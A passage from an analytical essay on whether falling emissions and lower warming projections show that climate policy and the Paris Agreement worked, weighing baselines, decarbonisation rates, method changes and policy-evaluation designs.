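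Pedersen and colleagues note that the lower end of the baseline range has risen from one generation to the next, probably because modellers updated each new set for recent emissions. If modellers start from the latest data, a baseline drawn up after a boom will tend to look high a decade later, and one drawn up after a slump will tend to look low.

### The record through 2025

The slowdown has continued since those studies. In the 2025 edition of their article, Hausfather and Friedlingstein estimate that total CO2 emissions grew 1.6% a year over 1959–2014, about five times the rate since then. The slow phase that began in 2013 is now about as long as the fast phase before it and roughly twice as long as the slow phase of the 1990s, which makes it harder to dismiss as temporary.

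Glen Peters's chart comparing actual emissions with successive generations of IPCC scenarios now runs through 2025, and Hausfather and colleagues reproduce it. They read the record as confirming the 2020 argument, and add that emissions could have doubled over the century, though a tripling was never very likely. The match Katz-Rosene found with SSP2-4.5 also supports that argument, since that scenario is well below the high baselines.

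Emissions grew 0.8% a year in the decade to 2024. That rate looks typical of the SSP baselines when their growth is averaged over the whole century, but it can look low compared with their growth in the first decade. Some of the lower baselines grow at first and decline only later, so their century averages understate their early growth.

The newest figures are not strong evidence in either direction. The projected dip in 2026 is due in large part to the disruption of oil supplies, and Peters said in the Global Carbon Project's announcement that a one-year drop is not a peak unless structural change is driving it.

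## Does falling below the cone show that climate policy worked?

In November 2025, the head of the UNFCCC told national leaders at the UN climate summit in Belém, Brazil, that without the Paris Agreement the world would still be heading for "up to 5 degrees" of warming (Stiell, 2025). He said the agreement had bent the curve below 3°C, which was "proof that climate cooperation works". Three days later, in *Paris Agreement is working to deliver real progress*, he told the opening session that the emissions curve had bent downwards "because of what was agreed in halls like this".

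His figure of 5°C is slightly above the top of the UNFCCC's cone, while his "below 3°C" matches the central estimates for current policies. Subtracting the middle of one range from the top of another exaggerates the improvement.

Roger Pielke Jr., one of the researchers behind the 2020 comparison of baselines with real emissions, rejects the argument altogether. In *The Paris Delusion*, he writes that the UNFCCC's cone consists of "erroneous projections" and that the lower band is a more up-to-date view of where the world is going. The old scenarios assumed a coal boom that, by 2020, was clearly not happening. On his account, the gap between the bands reflects corrected projections rather than the effect of policy. He makes the same complaint about news reports that used old IEA scenarios to show where the world had been heading, writing that "we now know that we were never going there."

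The evidence on coal supports him about the top of the cone, but his last sentence goes further than that evidence. Real emissions reflect the policies the world had, so they can't show where emissions would have gone without those policies. The objection is also weaker against the IEA and Climate Action Tracker, whose estimates just before Paris were 3.5 and 3.6°C, far below Stiell's 5°C.

### Did the economy decarbonise faster after Paris?

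Pielke proposes a test that needs no projections. He divides fossil CO2 by world GDP for each year from 1992 to 2024. He argues that this ratio should have started to fall faster if the Paris Agreement had made a difference. But it has kept falling at about 2% a year, and he finds no change between the eight years before Paris and the eight years after. To cut emissions by more than 80% by 2050, the ratio would have to fall by over 8% a year, which no country has come close to sustaining.

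The United Arab Emirates, Brazil and Saudi Arabia sped up the most, but slowdowns in China, Russia and Indonesia more than cancelled this out. The United States barely changed.

These are observed data, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that one agreement turned a 5°C future into a 3°C one. But the rate before Paris already included the effects of earlier policies, so policy may have raised the average in both periods. Nor does anyone know whether the rate would have stayed at 2% by itself. A country can close its least efficient factories only once, for example. Pielke's data would look the same under either of these invented histories:

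| Fall in CO2 per unit of GDP, % a year | Before Paris | After Paris |
|---|---|---|
| History A: without policy | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| History A: added by policy | 0 | 0 |
| History B: without policy | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| History B: added by policy | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Observed in both histories** | **2.0** | **2.0** |

CO2 per unit of GDP also combines two trends. According to the IPCC's *Emissions trends and drivers*, energy use per unit of GDP fell by 2% a year from 2010 to 2019, while CO2 per unit of energy fell by only 0.3%. Replacing coal with wind and solar mostly affects the second trend. If policy had doubled that decline to 0.6% a year, the combined decline would have gone from 2.3% to 2.6%, a difference that is easy to miss.

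The ratio varies from year to year with recessions, cold winters and fuel prices. If this variation has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point (a figure chosen for illustration), an eight-year average has a standard error of 1 ÷ √8 = 0.35 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.5 points. Only an acceleration of about 1 point a year would then stand out clearly. An acceleration of half a point a year would probably go unnoticed, although after eight years it would have cut emissions by about 4%, or 1.5 billion tonnes a year.

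Economic growth complicates the test further because decarbonisation tends to slow when growth does, so policy may have had an effect even if the decarbonisation rate held steady. Suppose GDP growth dropped from 3.5% to 2.6% a year while decarbonisation stayed at 2%. Emissions growth equals GDP growth minus the rate of decarbonisation, so slower economic growth would explain the slowdown in emissions growth, which on its own counts against policy. But if each point of lost GDP growth normally slows decarbonisation by 0.3 points, decarbonisation should have slipped to about 1.7%. Something, possibly policy, would have made up the difference.

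Researchers disagree on how fast carbon intensity, or CO2 per unit of GDP, has fallen. Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2025), in *Mitigation efforts to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and meet the Paris Agreement*, found that it fell by 25% between the Paris Agreement and 2024, or about 3.2% a year over nine years. Total emissions still rose by 5.6% because the economy grew faster than carbon intensity fell. According to Mapitics' *Economic Growth Undermines Paris Agreement Progress, New Study Finds* (2025), a blog summary of the paper, carbon intensity has fallen faster since Paris, the opposite of what Pielke found.

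The disagreement is probably mostly about GDP. A 25% fall in intensity together with a 5.6% rise in emissions implies that the world economy grew by 41%, or 3.8% a year. With Pielke's 2% annual fall in intensity, the same rise in emissions implies GDP growth of about 2.6% a year. World GDP grows faster when economists adjust for price differences between countries than when they use market exchange rates, because the adjustment gives more weight to fast-growing countries such as India and China. The test was meant to avoid modelling choices, but its result depends on the choice of GDP measure.

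Whichever figure is right, Pielke's comparison is good evidence against a dramatic break after 2015 but weak evidence against a modest effect. It also provides little evidence about the total effect of climate policies, many of which are older than the Paris Agreement.

### How much of the fall in expected warming is progress?

Hausfather and colleagues agree with Pielke that RCP8.5 was never a likely path for the world, but they also agree with the UNFCCC that something real has changed.

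In their calculation, RCP8.5 leads to about 4.5°C of warming by 2100 and the new Medium scenario, which follows current policies, leads to about 2.8°C, a difference of 1.7°C. The average baseline in the IPCC's 2022 database leads to about 3.5°C, only 0.7°C more than the Medium scenario. They attribute that 0.7°C to "progress on policy and technology". The other 1.0°C comes from using an extreme baseline instead of an average one, and required no government action.

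The result depends heavily on the baseline. The table subtracts the same 2.8°C from each of several starting points:

| Starting point | Warming by 2100, °C | Apparent progress, °C |
|---|---|---|
| Stiell's upper figure | 5 | 2.2 |
| No-policy band on the Our World in Data chart | 4.1 to 4.8 | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| RCP8.5 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Climate Action Tracker's current policies, 2015 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| IEA estimate from before Paris | 3.5 | 0.7 |
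| Average baseline, IPCC 2022 database | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Lowest baselines, with emissions close to RCP4.5 | About 2.8 | About 0 |

Hausfather and colleagues note that the IEA and Climate Action Tracker estimates are close to their average baseline, but the three figures measure different things. The first two already included the policies of 2015, while the baselines in the IPCC database mostly leave policy out. A fall below the IEA or Climate Action Tracker estimate therefore reflects only what has changed since 2015.

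Some of the 0.7°C gap may also come from differences other than policy and technology. The average baseline mixes storylines with very different populations and incomes, while the Medium scenario follows only SSP2. The 2.8°C that Hausfather and colleagues published in May 2026 was also provisional. In September, Hausfather put the finished Medium scenario at 2.9°C, which would reduce the progress to 0.6°C.

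They call the true baseline an "inherently unknowable counterfactual". They write that expected warming would probably have fallen even without the Paris Agreement because clean energy was getting cheaper, partly thanks to government support. So 0.7°C is a reasonable estimate of how far expectations have moved since the 2010s, but not of what the agreement achieved. It isn't an upper limit on what climate policy as a whole has achieved either, since earlier policies had already lowered some of the baselines.

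### Changes in the world and changes in method

The best-known alternative to the 0.7°C is Climate Action Tracker's fall in projected warming from 3.6°C to 2.6°C. A chart in its November 2025 update labels the whole degree as the effect of implemented policies. According to a note under the chart, however, historical inventories and the conversion rates for other greenhouse gases also changed between 2015 and 2025. Under a related chart, the analysts write that changes in their estimates "cannot solely be attributed to target improvements or real-world action". In October 2022, they also changed how they extend emissions to 2100. Applying the 2025 method to the policies of 2015 would show how much of the fall remains when the method is the same.

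Most of the improvement came in the first five years after Paris. Climate Action Tracker finds that its warming estimate has barely changed since about 2020 because two trends have offset each other. Recent emissions have been higher than its analysts projected in 2020, but in each update they project a faster fall after the global peak, as renewable energy gets cheaper and more widespread. The estimate therefore now depends more on cuts that have not yet happened.

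The recent editions show how hard it is to interpret a change of a tenth of a degree:

| Edition | Climate Action Tracker, current policies, °C | UNEP, current policies, °C | UNEP, pledges met, °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.6 to 2.8 |
| 2025 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 to 2.5 |
| 2026 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that year's improvement to changes in method and projects that the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement will cancel another 0.1°C. Together, these account for most of the 0.3°C fall in the pledges column. UNEP's executive director told reporters the new plans "barely move the needle" (Tandon and Keating, 2025, in *UNEP*). Climate Action Tracker's 0.1°C drop that year also came mostly from changes in method.

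In the 2026 editions, Climate Action Tracker's figure went back up to 2.7°C, again mostly for reasons other than new policies, and UNEP's estimate for pledges also rose. *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026), from IIASA, an Austrian research institute whose staff worked on the UN report, attributes the rise to changes in who takes part in the Paris Agreement and new estimates of past emissions. The changes in participation are real events, but the new estimates correct earlier figures and can raise the result without any country changing its behaviour.

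UNEP's 2026 report uses data from Climate Action Tracker's 2025 update, so an error in those data would affect both warming estimates, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. The estimates also use different probabilities. UNEP's 2.8°C has a 66% chance of not being exceeded, according to EconoTimes' *UNEP Finds Electricity Policies Cut Emissions 9% as Pledges Lag* (2026), while Climate Action Tracker's 2.7°C is a median, with a 50% chance. UNEP's median would be below 2.8°C.

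Even the gap to a climate target can shrink without progress. In UNEP's 2026 summary, reposted by Desdemona Despair, the 2035 gap between countries' pledges and a path back to 1.5°C is 16 billion tonnes. Measured against the previous year's 1.5°C path, it would have been 25 billion. UNEP replaced that path because it had become impossible, and the new one allows more warming. Rogelj, a lead author, warned that the smaller gap is not a sign of progress.

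### Comparing emissions before and after

Direct evaluations of policies also need counterfactuals, but these cover much less than a path for the whole world to 2100. An evaluator estimates what one country's power stations, or one city's cars, would have emitted over a few years without a particular measure.

The simplest design compares a place with its own past. For the world as a whole, Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that total greenhouse gas emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. Had the earlier rate continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 9%, or 5.5 billion tonnes, higher than they were. That difference can't safely be credited to the Paris Agreement, even though the break falls in the right year, because the analysts chose to split the data at 2015. Fossil CO2 growth had already slowed by 2013, and the earlier period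 includes China's coal boom, which was unlikely to be repeated.

Future Earth's *Tenfold increase in CO2 emissions cuts needed to stem climate emergency* (2021) reports that emissions fell in 25 of 36 high-income countries in 2016–2019 compared with 2011–2015. The average yearly fall was 3.6% in the UK, 0.9% in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. Emissions fell even after counting the carbon in imported goods, so moving factories abroad doesn't explain the result. Only 30 of 99 upper-middle-income countries saw a decrease.

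A fall in emissions doesn't show what caused it. US emissions fell while the federal government was rolling back climate rules, partly because cheap gas was replacing coal. Many measures that cut emissions in 2016–2019 also predated the Paris Agreement, since projects such as wind farms take years to plan and build.

Another approach starts from sudden drops in emissions and looks for a policy behind them. Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, reports the result that UNEP cites: countries or sectors had 69 large drops between 2000 and 2020, and 63 of them (91%) came within two years of a new or stronger climate-related policy, which sounds like strong evidence.

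How strong this evidence is depends on how often governments pass such policies. If new measures arrive at random, the chance that at least one fell in the two years before a given drop is 1 − *e*^(−2 × measures per year). For a sector that gets one measure every five years, this is 33%, so about 23 of the 69 drops would follow a policy by coincidence. For a sector that gets one measure a year, it is 86%, or about 60 drops, so finding 63 would not be surprising. The count also leaves out policies that no drop followed, so it helps to identify which policies can work but not how often policies do.

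### Comparing places with and without a policy

A stronger design adds a comparison group. If a country's power-sector emissions fall from 100 to 82 after it introduces a carbon price, while those in similar countries without one fall from 100 to 93, the evaluator estimates that the price cut emissions by 12%, because 82 is 88% of 93. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a recession or cheaper gas. It assumes that emissions in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the policy, which nobody can verify for the years after the policy began.

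UNEP's 2026 review covers more than 220 policy evaluations. EconoTimes reports that emissions in the electricity sector averaged 9% below a baseline that excluded the measures studied. Carbon taxes, emissions trading and other economic measures cut emissions by 5 to 13% in the sectors studied. UNEP warns that these results come from particular countries, sectors and periods and may not hold elsewhere. Researchers may also be more likely to evaluate large, well-documented policies than small or failed ones, which would raise the average reduction.

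Power stations emit about 14 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. Not every country has policies as effective as those in the studies, which cut emissions by 9%. If they all did, emissions without the policies would be roughly 14 ÷ 0.91 = 15.4 billion tonnes, or 1.4 billion more. That is close to the 1.5 billion tonnes in the example of an acceleration too small for Pielke's test to detect. So policy can have an effect of this size without a clear change in CO2 per unit of GDP.

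Comparing countries can also mislead. If a carbon price drives factories into a neighbouring country that serves as the comparison, emissions there rise and the policy looks more effective than it is. The opposite error may matter more for the climate. Germany's solar subsidies made panels cheaper in the countries an evaluator would compare Germany with, so emissions fell there too. The comparison subtracts this shared benefit, which may be the largest thing the subsidies achieved.

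The Paris Agreement is the hardest policy to test this way because almost every country joined at the same time, leaving no comparable group outside it. *Has the Paris Agreement Shaped Emission Trends?* (2025), a statistical study of 106 middle-income countries, describes the agreement's effect on emissions as uncertain. Differences between members are not the result of joining. Over the past decade, emissions fell in 63 countries by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes and rose in 124 by 7.2 billion, according to the UNEP summary on Desdemona Despair. Countries with falling emissions may have stronger policies, slower growth, or both.

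Xinhua also reports UNEP's estimate that wind and solar power avoided 4.1 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025. This is larger than the evaluations of individual policies would suggest, because it measures how much more CO2 would have been emitted if other power stations had generated the same electricity. The result depends on how many of those stations would have burned coal, which emits more than twice as much as gas per unit of electricity. Policy is not responsible for all of the reduction, since people would have bought some of the panels without support. But solar capacity grew seven times as much between 2013 and 2025 as forecasters had expected in 2015.

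### Running the baseline again with actual GDP

Analysts can also update an old baseline by replacing its projected population and GDP with the actual figures while keeping the model's assumptions about energy. They then compare the new path with real emissions. Any remaining gap can't come from a wrong growth forecast.

In this invented example, emissions start at 35.5 billion tonnes in 2015:

| | GDP growth, % a year | Growth of CO2 per GDP, % a year | Emissions in 2025, billion tonnes | Above real emissions |
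|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 3.2 | −1.4 | 42.5 | 4.8 |
| Re-run with actual GDP | 2.5 | −1.4 | 39.6 | 1.9 |
| Re-run, with slower growth also slowing decarbonisation | 2.5 | −1.2 | 40.4 | 2.7 |
| Real emissions | 2.5 | −1.9 | 37.7 | 0 |

Correcting GDP removes 2.9 billion tonnes of the 4.8-billion-tonne gap, leaving 1.9 billion. The third row also includes the 0.3-point link between growth and decarbonisation from the earlier example, which raises the remaining gap to 2.7 billion. Faster decarbonisation accounts for 40% or 57% of the original gap, depending on whether the link is included.

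Re-running the baselines that Burgess and colleagues tested would remove most of the gap up to 2017, because most of it arose from incomes that were lower than assumed. Jiang and colleagues found that economic growth offset the gains since the Paris Agreement. The two findings are compatible because growth was slower than the modellers had assumed but still fast enough to push emissions above their 2015 level.

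The gap that remains after a re-run is a fairer starting point for judging policy than the original gap, but it still reflects every mistake in the baseline's assumptions about coal and solar costs. A re-run can also remove too much, because it takes GDP as given. If a carbon tax slowed a country's growth, or cheap solar power sped it up, the GDP figures already include part of the policy's effect.
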